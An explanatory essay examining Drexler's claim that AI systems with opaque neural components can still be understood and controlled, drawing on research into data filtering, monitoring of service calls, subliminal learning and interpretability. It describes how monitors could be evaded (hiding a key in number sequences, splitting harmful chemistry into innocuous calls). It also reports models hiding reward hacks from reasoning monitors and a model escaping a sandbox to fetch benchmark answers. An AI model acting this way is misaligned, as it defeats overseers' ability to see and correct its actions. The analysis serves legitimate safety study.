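# Drexler's Claim That Opaque AI Components Allow Functional Transparency and Control

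## What did Drexler claim about opaque AI components?

K. Eric Drexler used "functional transparency" to mean knowing what the parts of an AI system do, what they have access to and how they interact, without knowing how each part works inside. In Section 9 of *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a book-length report from the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford, he argued that people can have this knowledge, and a good deal of control over the system, even when its parts are neural networks that nobody can read.

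### Why a trained network is opaque

Unlike an ordinary program, which contains rules that a programmer wrote, a neural network contains numbers. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, the philosopher Kathleen Creel explains why this makes networks hard to understand, using the simplest case, the perceptron. It multiplies each input $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if $\sum_i w_i x_i$ exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. Modern networks stack many layers of such units, and a training procedure adjusts the weights until the outputs are right. Nobody chooses the individual weights or records what they stand for.

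A neural network can be opaque even to an engineer who has its weights and input. In a smaller network, the engineer could trace every unit's response and predict the final answer, but would still not know why the network got the answer right or how much each unit contributed. Creel's example is the Large Hadron Collider, where physicists discard all but 100 of the 600 million particle collisions they detect each second. Some of them called the prospect of letting deep learning make that choice "a nightmare", because they could no longer reconstruct why a given collision was discarded.

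### Services in place of a single agent

Section 9 is part of Drexler's larger argument about the form that advanced AI will take. He opposes the picture of advanced AI as a unitary agent, a single system that holds goals, makes plans, acts on them, and perhaps rewrites itself. He finds this picture in I. J. Good's writing of the 1960s and in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Opacity in a unitary agent is alarming because nobody can see its goals and plans.

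Drexler's alternative is comprehensive AI services, or CAIS. A service delivers bounded results for a task, using bounded resources in bounded time. He argues that developers already work this way, picking a task, training a system for it, testing it and releasing a fixed version. In CAIS, general ability belongs to the whole collection of services, because the collection can build new ones.

Drexler's standard example is translation. A system must know some chemistry to translate a chemistry book well, and other books call for knowledge of history or human motives, so the ideal translator would know nearly everything. Yet in a talk also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2018) described that translator as a mathematical function from one string of characters to another, whose job ends once it produces the translation. He did not see it as an agent, however much it knows.

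One worry is that each of these services would itself be a neural network, so replacing one black box with many smaller ones may not help.

### The argument of Section 9

Drexler argues that opacity inside AI components "need not greatly impair understanding" of what the system does at a higher level. He does not promise better tools for reading networks. In section 9.2 he writes that deep-learning methods are opaque and may remain so, and that it "would be unwise to assume pervasive transparency".

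The reasoning comes from software engineering, where programmers separate what a module does from how it does it. Someone who calls a sorting routine needs to know its inputs and outputs, but not how its code works. Drexler applies this idea to trained components. The analogy is imperfect because the programmer who wrote a sorting routine can check its code against a specification, but nobody can do that with the inside of a large network. Knowledge of what the network does has to come from outside it. Drexler points to evidence such as the component's development history, its computing resources, its communication channels, and whether it can change after release.

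Drexler describes the mechanisms in sections 9.3 to 9.7. Developers can infer what information and skills a component lacks from what its training left out (9.3), restrict its information and resources (9.4), supply a capability from outside so that the component does not develop its own (9.5), train another network to test what a representation contains (9.6), and monitor which kinds of subtask a system calls on (9.7). Elsewhere in the report, Drexler gives a longer list of mechanisms, adapted from his 2015 work, which includes distilling a model to limit how much information it holds and restarting a system from a saved checkpoint to control what it retains.

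In section 9.4, Drexler claims that restrictions at the boundary apply to both neural and hand-written programs, on any kind of hardware, and that they scale to systems "of any level of intelligence and competence". He is much more cautious in section 9.8, where he says that listing possible control measures does not mean asserting that any particular one "will be necessary or sufficient". He leaves the AI community to decide which measures to use, and how intensively, as it learns which systems are reliable, which fail and which produce disturbing surprises.

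The two passages are consistent if the first is about where the restrictions apply and the second is about how much they achieve. A component cannot pass on information it does not have, however capable it is, but it may still be harmful after developers have withheld some information from it.

### A weak reading and a strong one

These pages can be read as making a weaker or a stronger claim. The weaker claim is that people can substantially understand and control a whole system even if its components are opaque. The stronger claim is that readable structure and interfaces are enough to make such a system safe.

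The wording of Section 9 supports the weak reading. Its summary concludes that "substantial high-level understanding and control is compatible with relaxed understanding" of what goes on inside. An early footnote in the report likewise says that a system can be transparent even if its components are opaque, and Section 17.6 repeats the point for components trained by reinforcement learning, which shapes behaviour through reward signals. These passages describe what is possible. The summary of Section 9 adds that people can shape and monitor the flow of information between components "if we choose", which leaves open whether anyone will.

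Strictly speaking, a single system with opaque parts that people could still understand and steer would be enough to show compatibility. The word "substantial" makes Drexler's claim more than trivial. The relevant evidence is therefore how much understanding and control the mechanisms provide, for which components, and with what trade-offs.

Other parts of the report seem to support the strong reading, but their arguments rely on more than interfaces. The heading of I.7 presents translation as "a safe, potentially superintelligent service", which Drexler bases on the task being bounded. In 4.4 he writes that architectures which keep to the services model "can readily avoid classic risks" of superintelligent, self-modifying agents, but he also appeals to diversity and competition among services, with some proposing and others criticising.

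Drexler's claim that a system with opaque components can be transparent is easily restated as a claim that it is. Rohin Shah (2019) did this in a summary also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, writing that services in the CAIS model interact through clearly defined channels, so the system is "interpretable and transparent" although each service may be opaque. Shah did not adopt the strong reading, however, and warned that CAIS does not automatically bring safety, since AI systems would still take high-impact actions and a single wrong one could be catastrophic.

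Drexler rejects the strong reading. In 18.9 he imagines a reinforcement-learning system with full access to the internet and the objective of moving as much money as possible into certain accounts. Such a system might bet on a falling share price and then manipulate the news, or crash a power grid, to make the bet pay. He writes that distinct levels in a system give people points of control, but that "having affordances for control in itself precludes neither accidents nor abuse". This rules out a possibility left open by the disclaimer in 9.8, which refers only to "any particular measure" and so, read literally, allows that all the measures together might suffice.

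Drexler also writes in Section 7.7 that adherence to the services model "by no means guarantees benign behaviors". In Section 12.10 he sees no bright line between safe services and unsafe agents, and he points out that people could use the services to build the agents. In Section 14 he lists further risks, including that closely interacting services might start to behave like an agent that nobody designed. He calls for more study of this risk and does not claim to have a remedy.

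### What others mean by functional transparency

The term "functional transparency" can mislead, because Creel uses it to mean something close to the opposite of what Drexler means. She means knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules by which a system turns an input into an output. A trained network does not yield this knowledge, and Drexler thinks people can largely do without it.

Drexler's idea is closer to Creel's structural transparency, which is knowledge of how a program's parts produce its result. His version is coarser because the parts are whole models, and he doesn't ask for an explanation of what happens inside them. Creel also describes run transparency, which is knowledge of a program as it ran on one occasion, with its actual hardware and data. Records of the messages that services exchange would provide some of this knowledge.

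Creel argues that each of these kinds of knowledge can exist without the others. This supports Drexler in that people may know a system's structure without knowing its algorithms, but it also means that they can't learn what the parts compute from a good map of them. She also discusses climate models, which scientists build by joining sub-models of the atmosphere, oceans, ice and other systems, and patching the joints with local fixes that have no theoretical motivation. The interactions can become too tangled to map accurately, even though people wrote the code and can read it.

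In *The fallacy of inscrutability*, the computer scientist Joshua Kroll (2018) independently reached a view much like Drexler's. He writes about governing software that makes decisions about people, such as credit scoring, not about superintelligence. Kroll argues that people can always understand a technology at a higher level, through its design and operating goals or through its inputs, outputs and outcomes, and that they often do not need to know the precise mechanism. For example, an advertising company may be unable to explain why a particular person saw a particular advertisement, but it knows what the system is for and measures whether it works.

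Kroll's version of the idea requires validation. A lending model might learn that well-dressed borrowers repay their loans. Even if the correlation is strong, dressing well does not make anyone creditworthy, and Kroll expects a proper validation process to reject the model. In his view, builders who apply machine learning to data without questioning such correlations have chosen inscrutability, and he calls the result malpractice. Stating a system's purpose is therefore not enough, because only testing can show whether the system serves it. Testing is useful even when the code is readable. Creel reports that cosmologists ran the same model in two standard software packages, compared the results, and found coding errors that their field had not known about.

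### How the claim changed after 2019

Drexler finished the report just before large language models, which are networks that learn to predict text, changed the field. He had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but a single language model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. In 2023 he judged that the ways people were applying language models fitted Section 9, though he said so in one sentence and didn't work through any examples. His judgement is harder to accept for 9.3 than for some other parts of the section. There he had written that skills far from a component's task would be "reliably absent", but a general language model used only for translation has many such skills.

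Drexler's open agency model, from the same year, does not depend on narrow components. In it, generative models produce competing plans, other models criticise and compare them, and people choose among them. Task-focused agents then carry out the chosen plan in increments, on a budget and a schedule, while separate systems monitor the results so that people can revise the plan. He stressed that these are roles and that "division of labor does not imply division of competence", so a large model of any capability could fill any of them.

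In Drexler's 2019 account, much of the transparency came from knowing what a component lacked, whereas in the open agency model it comes from the plans that components must produce. The systems that carry out a plan must be able to interpret it, so people can probably read it too, with caveats. If a planner explains its plan badly, people have a reason to reject it. Drexler's claim about safety was still comparative. He wrote that separate roles and greater transparency can make imperfect alignment techniques (methods for getting models to do what people intend) more effective and failures less catastrophic.

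Drexler (2025) later went further in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, arguing that people can get trustworthy answers from systems they do not individually trust. The essay reprints Section 20 of the 2019 report, which describes how to keep AI systems from colluding by using many of them, giving them different histories and opposed objectives, limiting communication between them, and having them treat each problem without memory of earlier ones. Drexler thinks such conditions could "effectively preclude" deceptive collusion, a stronger claim than any he makes for the measures in Section 9.

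By January 2026 the claim about trust had become central. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler (2026) wrote that "trustworthiness emerges from task and governance structures" and does not require every component to be reliable. This is close to the strong reading, but the structure he relies on now includes rival models, auditors and human decision-makers, whereas Section 9 had mainly boundaries and observation. In a footnote he grants that real risks remain, including deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well only as long as doing so serves some other goal. He regards these risks as engineering and governance problems, not as inevitable consequences of capability.

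The 2026 essay also relaxes the premise of Section 9.2. Drexler now expects knowledge to move out of "opaque parameter blobs" and into explicit stores that people can update, which would leave less hidden inside a component. The argument in Section 9 does not depend on that forecast, since he wrote it for the case in which the networks stay unreadable.

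## Can limits on data, resources and tools bound what a black box can do?

Even when nobody understands how a network works inside, its developers still choose what it trains on, how much memory and computing time it gets, and which other programs it can call. In sections 9.3 to 9.5 of *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler argues that each of these choices limits what the network can do. His predictions are specific enough to compare with what has happened since.

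### Constraints from outside

Section 12.7 of the same report lists six constraints that developers can apply without understanding a system's internal representations. Drexler (2015) had already worked out most of them in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*. He imagined an emergency in which AI systems had begun improving themselves rapidly, nobody could see inside them, and commercial pressure would lead people to use them before anyone had a full solution to the dangers.

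| Constraint | How it works | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge metering | Developers control and audit what the system learns from | Bounds the scope of its information |
| Model distillation | An AI system rebuilds another in the smallest form that still passes its tests | Bounds the quantity of its information |
| Checkpoint/restart | Each task begins from the same saved state | Controls what the system retains |
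| Focused curricula | Each copy of a learner studies one specialty | Produces task specialists |
| Specialist composition | Several specialists work on parts of one problem | Handles complex tasks with narrow parts |
| Optimisation as a constraint | Training penalises the use of resources | Leaves little room for other functions |

The 2015 report uses an engineering design system to illustrate how these limits fit together. One program chats and sketches with the human engineer. Another turns the request into a formal, physical description and passes only that to the components that generate and test designs. The design components never have to handle ordinary language, and they can start every job from the same fixed state.

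Drexler did not think these limits made the system safe, because developers could combine narrow specialists into a system with effectively unconstrained abilities. He also did not say which of the measures are independent, so that their protections multiply, and which can fail in the same way.

### Information that a component never received

In 9.3, Drexler argues that if a system never receives a piece of information, either while it trains or while it runs, then nothing it computes, stores or produces can contain that information. A standard result of information theory, the data-processing inequality, makes this precise. Let $S$ be a secret, $X$ everything that a component receives, and $Y$ its output. The mutual information $I(S;X)$ is the number of bits by which knowing $X$ reduces uncertainty about $S$. If $S$ can affect $Y$ only through $X$, then

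$$I(S;Y) \le I(S;X).$$

The proof takes two steps. The information that $X$ and $Y$ jointly carry about $S$ splits up in two ways:

$$I(S;X) + I(S;Y \mid X) = I(S;Y) + I(S;X \mid Y).$$

Someone who already has $X$ learns nothing more about $S$ from $Y$, so the second term on the left is zero. The last term on the right cannot be negative, so the inequality follows. The argument does not depend on how the component works or how intelligent it is, which is why Drexler can apply it to systems of any intelligence.

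Suppose that $S$ is a random 128-bit key and the component sees only a 20-bit summary of it. There are $2^{20}$ possible summaries, and each leads to one best guess, so the guesses can be right for at most $2^{20}$ of the $2^{128}$ keys. The chance of guessing the key from the component's output is therefore at most

$$\frac{2^{20}}{2^{128}} = 2^{-108}.$$

Random choices inside the component do not help, because they only select among guessing rules that all obey the same bound.

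The bound holds only if $X$ includes everything the component receives. A component that retains a different 20-bit summary from each of seven occasions may hold 140 bits, more than enough to determine a 128-bit key. Restarting it from a checkpoint each time prevents it from accumulating the summaries, although other parts of the system might pool its outputs. A lock's responses to guesses are also inputs. If the component had 100 of the 128 bits and could try keys in the lock, it would need at most $2^{28}$ attempts, about 268 million, which a computer can make quickly. Developers therefore have to count prompts, stored notes, search results and the responses of anything the component can probe as part of $X$.

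### Facts that the remaining data imply

Random keys are an easy case because they can't be inferred from anything else. Drexler's own examples are similar. He says in section 9.3 that nobody could infer a Wikipedia article from knowledge of physics that contains no language. In 2015 he argued that a learner without language data could not guess a dictionary, because it would have no reason to produce English rather than Chinese or Klingon.

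Most facts have more connections to other facts. A developer might delete every mention of a city's name but leave its distances to other cities. One distance places the unknown city on a circle around a known one. A second distance gives another circle, which usually crosses the first at two points, and a third distance usually rules one out. Deleting the name therefore hardly reduces $I(S;X)$.

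Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, ran this experiment on language models. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 (gave it further training) on distances and compass directions between known cities and five places (Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos) labelled with random numbers, such as "City 50337". The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres away, so the model could not just pick a near neighbour, and the researchers added noise so that it could not match figures it had memorised. Each model was trained on 25,225 examples, none of which included a question about which city a number stood for.

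The researchers then asked ten such models for the country, the city and a typical food of each place. Without writing out any reasoning that a person could inspect, the models consistently beat a baseline that paired the right answers with questions about the wrong places. When the researchers put up to 200 examples into the prompt instead of training on them, and allowed no written reasoning, GPT-3.5 essentially failed. The model seems to have worked out the cities during training.

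This is a smaller feat than inferring a whole missing subject, because GPT-3.5 had already learned a great deal about Paris and the researchers had withheld only the link between Paris and a number. GPT-3.5 was also unreliable, especially where the hidden structure was complex. But GPT-4 did better on every task where Treutlein and colleagues compared the two, and current models are far stronger than either.

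The inequality caps the information any component can extract at $I(S;X)$, but a weak component may extract much less. If developers test a weak model and find that it lacks some fact, they have therefore learned little about what a stronger model would get from the same data. Drexler acknowledged this difficulty in 2015, when he wrote that for informal knowledge of the world "the extent of inferential knowledge may be extraordinarily hard to judge". His later claim that limits at the boundary work at any level of intelligence is true of the cap, but it does not extend to developers' ability to estimate the cap.

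### What filtering achieves in practice

Treutlein and colleagues studied a few planted facts, but O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to remove a whole area of knowledge by training language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on filtered text. They targeted biology that is harmless in itself but stands in for knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Their filter flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a blocklist. In a two-stage version, a small classifier then reviewed some of the flagged documents and restored those it judged harmless. This version added less than 1% to the computation that training required. The strict version discarded every flagged document, which removed 8.42% of all documents in the main training stage.

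It was hard to measure whether the models were ignorant, because a program that always picks the longest of the four answers scores 46% on the standard test. The researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models scored at chance on that version, while their general abilities showed no decline.

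The effect of filtering also withstood further training. Methods that suppress knowledge after training usually fail within several hundred steps of further training, but the filtered models resisted 10,000 steps on about 305 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant scientific text. O'Brien and colleagues compared them with models that had undergone circuit breaking, which retrains a model so that its internal response to a harmful topic bears no relation to the original one. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but made no difference to the filtered models. This is good evidence for Drexler's approach because it shows a practical difference between a component that lacks information and one in which the information is only suppressed.

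Filtering limited the models much less when they were given the relevant text. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and both filtered and unfiltered models answered well when each question came with its abstract. A model that can search the web can fetch such passages itself, so it regains any missing facts that it can find and understand. The researchers point out that a person could also have done the search in these cases, which limits how much help the model adds.

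Circuit breaking stopped models from using the supplied passage, which filtering did not do. But none of the defences, alone or combined, withstood an attacker who both trained the model further and gave it the passage. Drexler asked about this kind of shared failure in 2015.

This is consistent with 9.3, where Drexler requires information to be absent in use as well as in training. Filtering the training data is therefore not enough, because the model must also be kept from the information while it is running. That failed in August 2026, when Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, escaped a test sandbox and found a benchmark's answers online, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

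Moonshot's next model shows that a skill can be harder to remove than a body of facts. The company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it planned to publish. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes Moonshot's in-house test of the effect. The model receives a program's source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to exploit a recently disclosed flaw to run code of its choice. A version trained with the cyberattack material included solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. Constantin reports that the older K3 had solved 33.3%.

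The cuts doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model kept about five-sixths of the improvement over K3. This comparison doesn't cleanly test the effect of missing information, because Moonshot built the new model on the same base as K3, made its cuts only in the later stages of training, and kept the general programming tasks.

Programming skill probably explains much of the exploit-writing ability that remained, since anyone who can write and debug complex software has most of the skills needed to write an exploit. Drexler said only that a system would reliably lack skills far from its task, such as theorem-proving in a vision system. Exploit-writing is close to programming, so his principle offers little help to developers who want a system that can program but can't write exploits.

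### Whether efficiency drives out other abilities

Limiting a system's resources doesn't restrict its data, but it leaves less capacity for abilities the task doesn't need. In Section 8, Drexler observes that a race car cannot carry a load of passengers and a bus will never set a land speed record. He expects the same of AI systems, so that an efficient translation system "will never plan a vehicle path".

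In symbols, suppose developers choose a system to minimise

$$L + \lambda C,$$

where $L$ is its error on the task, $C$ is the cost of the resources it uses, and $\lambda$ is the weight they give to cost. An ability that adds to $C$ without reducing $L$ makes the total worse, so optimisation should remove it, and stronger optimisation should remove it more thoroughly. Drexler notes in 8.5 that $\lambda$ need not reflect market prices. Developers can set it high on purpose, to leave a system little capacity for planning or modelling anything outside its job.

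General language models developed in the opposite direction, toward broader knowledge. They are trained to predict text of every kind, so knowledge of nearly any subject lowers $L$. Abilities may also share parts of the network, in which case removing one saves little. And once a company has paid for a general model, using it for translation is often cheaper than training a separate translator.

Drexler conceded part of this in 2023. He admitted that he had expected specialised systems, and he revisited Section 13 of his report, which had argued that putting every ability into one agent hides a great deal of complexity without reducing it. He wrote that language models suggest how broad functionality can fit into a single system, and that this undercuts his argument "significantly (but not decisively)". He still saw pressure on language models to become smaller and cheaper, but added that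 greater capability raises demand, which leads to more running copies, more total resource use and more unexpected consequences.

He replied that developers still specialise general models, through further training on one domain, reinforcement learning, and prompts that set the context. He summed this up as "Generality facilitates specialization". The subtitle of a June 2025 essay in Drexler's newsletter *AI Prospects* goes further: "even being a generalist becomes a specialized role".

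The reply defends the idea that AI will come as a set of services, but it gives much less support to the claim that optimisation limits what each component can do. A prompt that asks for a translation leaves the model's other abilities in place, and further training may not remove them either. Jain and colleagues (2023), quoted by O'Brien and colleagues, found that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that more training can quickly revive.

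Distillation into a much smaller model is a better candidate, because a small model has to leave something out. In Section 30 of the 2019 report, Drexler imagines an extreme version in which competing AI systems strip a general learner down to the shortest description that can still learn its test tasks. This would remove geography, history, chemistry and almost everything else about the world. Developers could then teach each copy only what its job requires. General language models start with most of this knowledge about the world, so developers would have to accept the drawbacks of a different kind of training.

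Moonshot's experience also counts against the expectation that stronger optimisation makes a system focus more narrowly on its task. According to Maier, the model's ability to find and exploit flaws rose steadily as Moonshot increased the amount of later-stage training, although nobody set out to teach it hacking. The training mix did include some security tasks, so the skill was partly related to what the model was trained on, but most of the gain remained when those tasks were removed.

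The argument has a further gap even where efficiency does count. In 9.4, Drexler accepts that a component might perform unknown tasks, and claims only that these will not be "both costly and irrelevant to external objectives". This does not rule out unknown tasks that need little computation. A 128-bit key fits into 16 bytes, and hiding it in a long message would barely increase a penalty on computing time. Scarce resources are a more plausible defence against harm that requires extended planning or a detailed model of the world.

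### External tools in place of internal abilities

Section 9.5 is about abilities that developers would prefer to keep outside the network. Drexler predicts that, under appropriate optimisation pressures, a system that trains with access to an efficient external resource "will not itself develop equivalent capabilities". For example, a network that can call a calculator throughout its training gains nothing from learning long division, and if its capacity is scarce, learning it would leave less for other tasks. After training, the network has to use the calculator for arithmetic, and developers can test the calculator separately, replace it or switch it off.

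The effect Drexler describes depends heavily on "appropriate optimization pressures". In ordinary training, a language model's score improves when it predicts that "Paris" follows "the capital of France is", so training favors storing the fact. Adding a search tool later does not erase it. To produce that effect, developers would need to let the model look up the fact before predicting it, and stop rewarding recall from memory.

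To test directly whether access to a database keeps a model from memorising facts, researchers could train two otherwise identical models, one with a database and one without, then take the database away and compare what each can still answer. The open-book experiment in *Deep Ignorance* showed that a model can make good use of facts it never memorised. But *Deep Ignorance* prevented memorisation by removing the facts from the training data, so the experiment doesn't show whether access to a database would have had the same effect.

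O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could use the separation by running a filtered model on its own servers and connecting it to a database of sensitive biology only for users it trusts. The company would then control access to the knowledge without having to find or suppress anything inside the network.

The engineering system in Drexler's 2015 report already had a store of this kind. A curator program saves designs that are new and perform well, and the components that generate designs can consult the catalogue, so the system gains experience while its components stay fixed. In the subtitle of *Large Knowledge Models*, a March 2025 essay in *AI Prospects*, Drexler proposes "deeply integrated knowledge" as a target for differential acceleration, which means speeding up some technologies relative to others. If knowledge moves out of the weights and into explicit stores, as he predicted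 in 2026, people will be able to inspect it, correct it and restrict access to it.

But an external store adds to a component's inputs, which works against the limits in 9.3. A catalogue of approved designs adds a narrow range of information that developers can audit, while the open web adds almost everything people have published, including whatever the developers filtered out of the training data.

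## Can people tell what a system is doing by watching its parts interact?

When a component has to call an external tool or data store, each call can leave a record. In section 9.7, Drexler proposes that people use these records to work out what a system is doing. In section 9.6, he also proposes training another network to find out what information a component's internal numbers contain.

### Patterns of calls between services

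The proposal in 9.7 rests on Drexler's picture of task-space, in which every task is a point, similar tasks lie close together, and each service covers a region. A system working on a large job calls on services in several regions, so different jobs produce different patterns of calls. In Drexler's example, a system that organises food production would normally call services for preparing and delivering food, but a call to a service for synthesising neurotoxins to deliver in food might trigger a warning. Whoever reads the warning does not need to know how the chemistry service works. Drexler calls this "a kind of 'mind reading'" and adds that developers could also bar a system from parts of task-space.

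Drexler's example is unusually easy because the description of the service reveals the crime. A food company has good reasons to ask about toxins, such as checking for contamination, so a monitor that reacts to every such query will mostly flag legitimate work. Suppose one job in a million is an attempted poisoning, and the monitor flags every attempt but also one legitimate job in a thousand. Out of a million jobs, it would raise about 1,001 warnings, only one of them real. Looking at the whole pattern of calls, as Drexler suggests, should reduce the false alarms, but a careful poisoner could still request the synthesis as a series of chemistry steps that each look ordinary.

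### What one general model leaves to observe

The method depends on having many distinct services. If a system can choose among $n$ services, the name of the one it calls carries at most $\log_2 n$ bits of information. With 1,024 services, that is 10 bits per call. With one service, it is $\log_2 1 = 0$ bits, and an observer learns only that the system called it again. A general language model can plan a menu, recall some toxicology and draft a delivery schedule in one response, without calling any other service.

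Some large models have internal divisions that developers could record. A mixture-of-experts network sends each piece of text to a few of its many sub-networks, known as experts. But Drexler notes in Section 21 that these experts specialise by syntax as well as meaning, so the routing may reflect grammar as much as subject. He also expects the best division of expertise to be "soft". Developers would choose it for efficiency, not to restrict what any part can do, so it may be of little use to someone monitoring the system.

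Even a general model has to call on something else to send a message, run code or place an order, so people can still observe its actions. But they can't see most of "the considerations that go into a particular action", which Drexler hoped people could learn from the calls that come before it.

Drexler's answer comes from the open agency model, in which people can read the plans that pass between roles, even if one large model fills every role. He writes that "Plans are not Transformer activations", where activations are the numbers inside a language model. People can also compare the plan with the calls the system then makes. If a plan for a canteen never mentions toxins and the system then orders the precursors of one, something is wrong, whichever model wrote the plan. Drexler was less hopeful about agents built around a single language model, which he called "opaque, unitary, and perhaps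 not the best point of departure" for safe AI.

This answer relies heavily on text. A record of calls shows what a system did, but a model writes the plans, and a plan can convey things that a person misses even after reading every word.

### What an ordinary-looking message can carry

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, an effect in which one language model passes a trait to another through data with no visible connection to it. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied when this happens. They instructed a "teacher" model to love a particular animal and asked it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discarded answers containing anything except numbers and separators, kept 10,000 examples, and trained a "student" model on them. The student never saw the instruction about the animal. They then gave the student 50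 prompts, such as a question about its favourite animal, and collected 100 answers to each.

In one version of the experiment, training raised the share of the student's answers that mentioned wolves from 8.9% to 97.9%. The student was a 7-billion-parameter model called Qwen2.5.

It is also fragile. That version used a system prompt (a standing instruction at the start of every conversation) that identified the model as ChatGPT. When Nief and colleagues trained the student with that prompt and tested it with Qwen's usual one, it mentioned wolves in only 0.9% of answers. The percentages below all come from the same training settings.

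| System prompt in training | Tested with the Qwen prompt | Tested with no prompt | Tested with the ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.8% | 12.9% | 18.8% |
| None | 1.6% | 19.9% | 18.0% |
| ChatGPT | 0.9% | 13.0% | 97.9% |

The training method matters too. Nief and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning that freezes a model's original weight matrix $W_0$ and learns a correction to it:

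$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA.$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. The matrix $B$ has $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows, so a larger rank $r$ allows a richer correction. With the Qwen prompt in both training and testing, the share of answers mentioning wolves was 1.0% at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 22.0% at rank 256. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. They found no effect for dolphins at any rank, or for any animal in the model Llama 3.1. They also cite Schrodi and colleagues, who traced the signal to the few positions where the student and teacher would predict different tokens, and eliminated the effect by excluding those positions from training.

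Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an unstable way to transmit behaviour. That may be true of the small open models they tested, but Cloud and colleagues had found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which they trained through OpenAI's service. OpenAI does not publish the details of its training method, so nobody outside the company can check whether the same explanation applies to them.

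Most of this research also assumes that the teacher and student are similar models. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) cites an exception in which Draganov and colleagues passed biases between different model families using a simple dataset built around concise answers. No defence they tried reliably detected the biases in the data. In another method from the same review, researchers take ordinary preference data, in which each item pairs a better answer with a worse one, and keep only the pairs where a biased model favours the better answer more strongly than an unbiased model does. The remaining examples are unaltered, so inspecting them one at a time would not reveal the bias.

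This is consistent with Drexler's claim in 9.4 that a component cannot transfer information it does not have, since the teacher had the trait. But it shows that people cannot always tell what a message transfers by reading it. The danger is greatest during development, when builders train one component on another's output, as in the distillation Drexler recommends. Components that stay fixed while they exchange messages do not learn from them in this way.

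Fixed components could still pass coded information in their messages. A three-digit number has 1,000 possible values and can carry $\log_2 1000 \approx 9.97$ bits, so 13 such numbers can hold a 128-bit key. Limiting the form of messages protects against this more dependably than reading them. A critic that may only pick one of four plans can send at most two bits per decision through that choice, however capable it is.

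### When training acts on what people read

Developers can also damage a readable channel by accident. Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for reward hacking reached the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking is taking shortcuts that score well without doing the task as intended. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Over the run, signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while words about hacking in its reasoning became 61% less frequent. The share of hacks the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

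Anyone who judged the run by its vocabulary would have concluded that cheating had more than halved. If the 26% rise is a fair measure of the number of hacks, unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled, since $1.26 \times 36.4 / 11.2 \approx 4.1$. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer an input to the penalty, the model mentioned its hacks at a roughly constant rate, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to leave hacks unmentioned.

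The same thing could happen to the records in 9.7. Suppose developers penalise the food-production system in training whenever it sets off the neurotoxin warning. This rewards the system for avoiding toxins, but equally for doing the chemistry internally or spreading the work over services with harmless-sounding names. Developers can avoid this by using warnings to decide what to investigate and keeping them out of the training signal.

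A model may also be able to control what its reasoning shows before anyone knows to test for this ability. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more of it than any model current in October 2026, and that nobody knew this when the model came out because the benchmark did not yet exist. The UK AI Security Institute wrote in its *Technical primer* (2026) that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops, and reported in the same month that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

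### Looking for information inside a component

As text becomes less informative, the method in 9.6 becomes more important. In Drexler's example, if a second network can use a component's internal representation to recognise images, the representation must contain image information, but if the network cannot, he writes, it "likely doesn't".

The word "likely" matters here. Let $Z$ be the representation and $S$ the information that people are looking for. If the second network predicts $S$ from $Z$ better than chance on fresh examples, then the mutual information $I(S;Z) > 0$, so $Z$ contains information about $S$. But failure may only mean that the network was too small or had too few examples to learn from. Even if the network succeeds, the component may never use the information it holds. Developers also have to decide beforehand what to look for and collect labelled examples of it.

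*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer technique that doesn't need labels. The technique trains two copies of the language model being studied. One copy receives the model's internal numbers, $h$, and writes a description of them in ordinary language. The other receives only the description and produces an estimate of the numbers, $\hat{h}$. Training rewards the pair for bringing $\hat{h}$ closer to $h$, which is possible only if the description carries information about $h$.

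This training does not reward descriptions for being true or easy to understand, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge. Since both copies come from the same model, they might come to use wording that conveys more to each other than to a human reader, as the number sequences did in subliminal learning. In practice, the descriptions became more informative during training in all three Claude models the researchers measured. They used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so, then checked these findings with independent methods. In a separate test, AI agents investigating a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned did better when they had the descriptions.

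This is much more than Drexler promised in 2019, though it falls short of a full account of how a network works. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's team has moved away from seeking such an account and toward safety work that can produce results within 18 months. Tools that translate internal activity into text now underlie monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Smith and seven colleagues had described a similar shift at Google DeepMind in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025).

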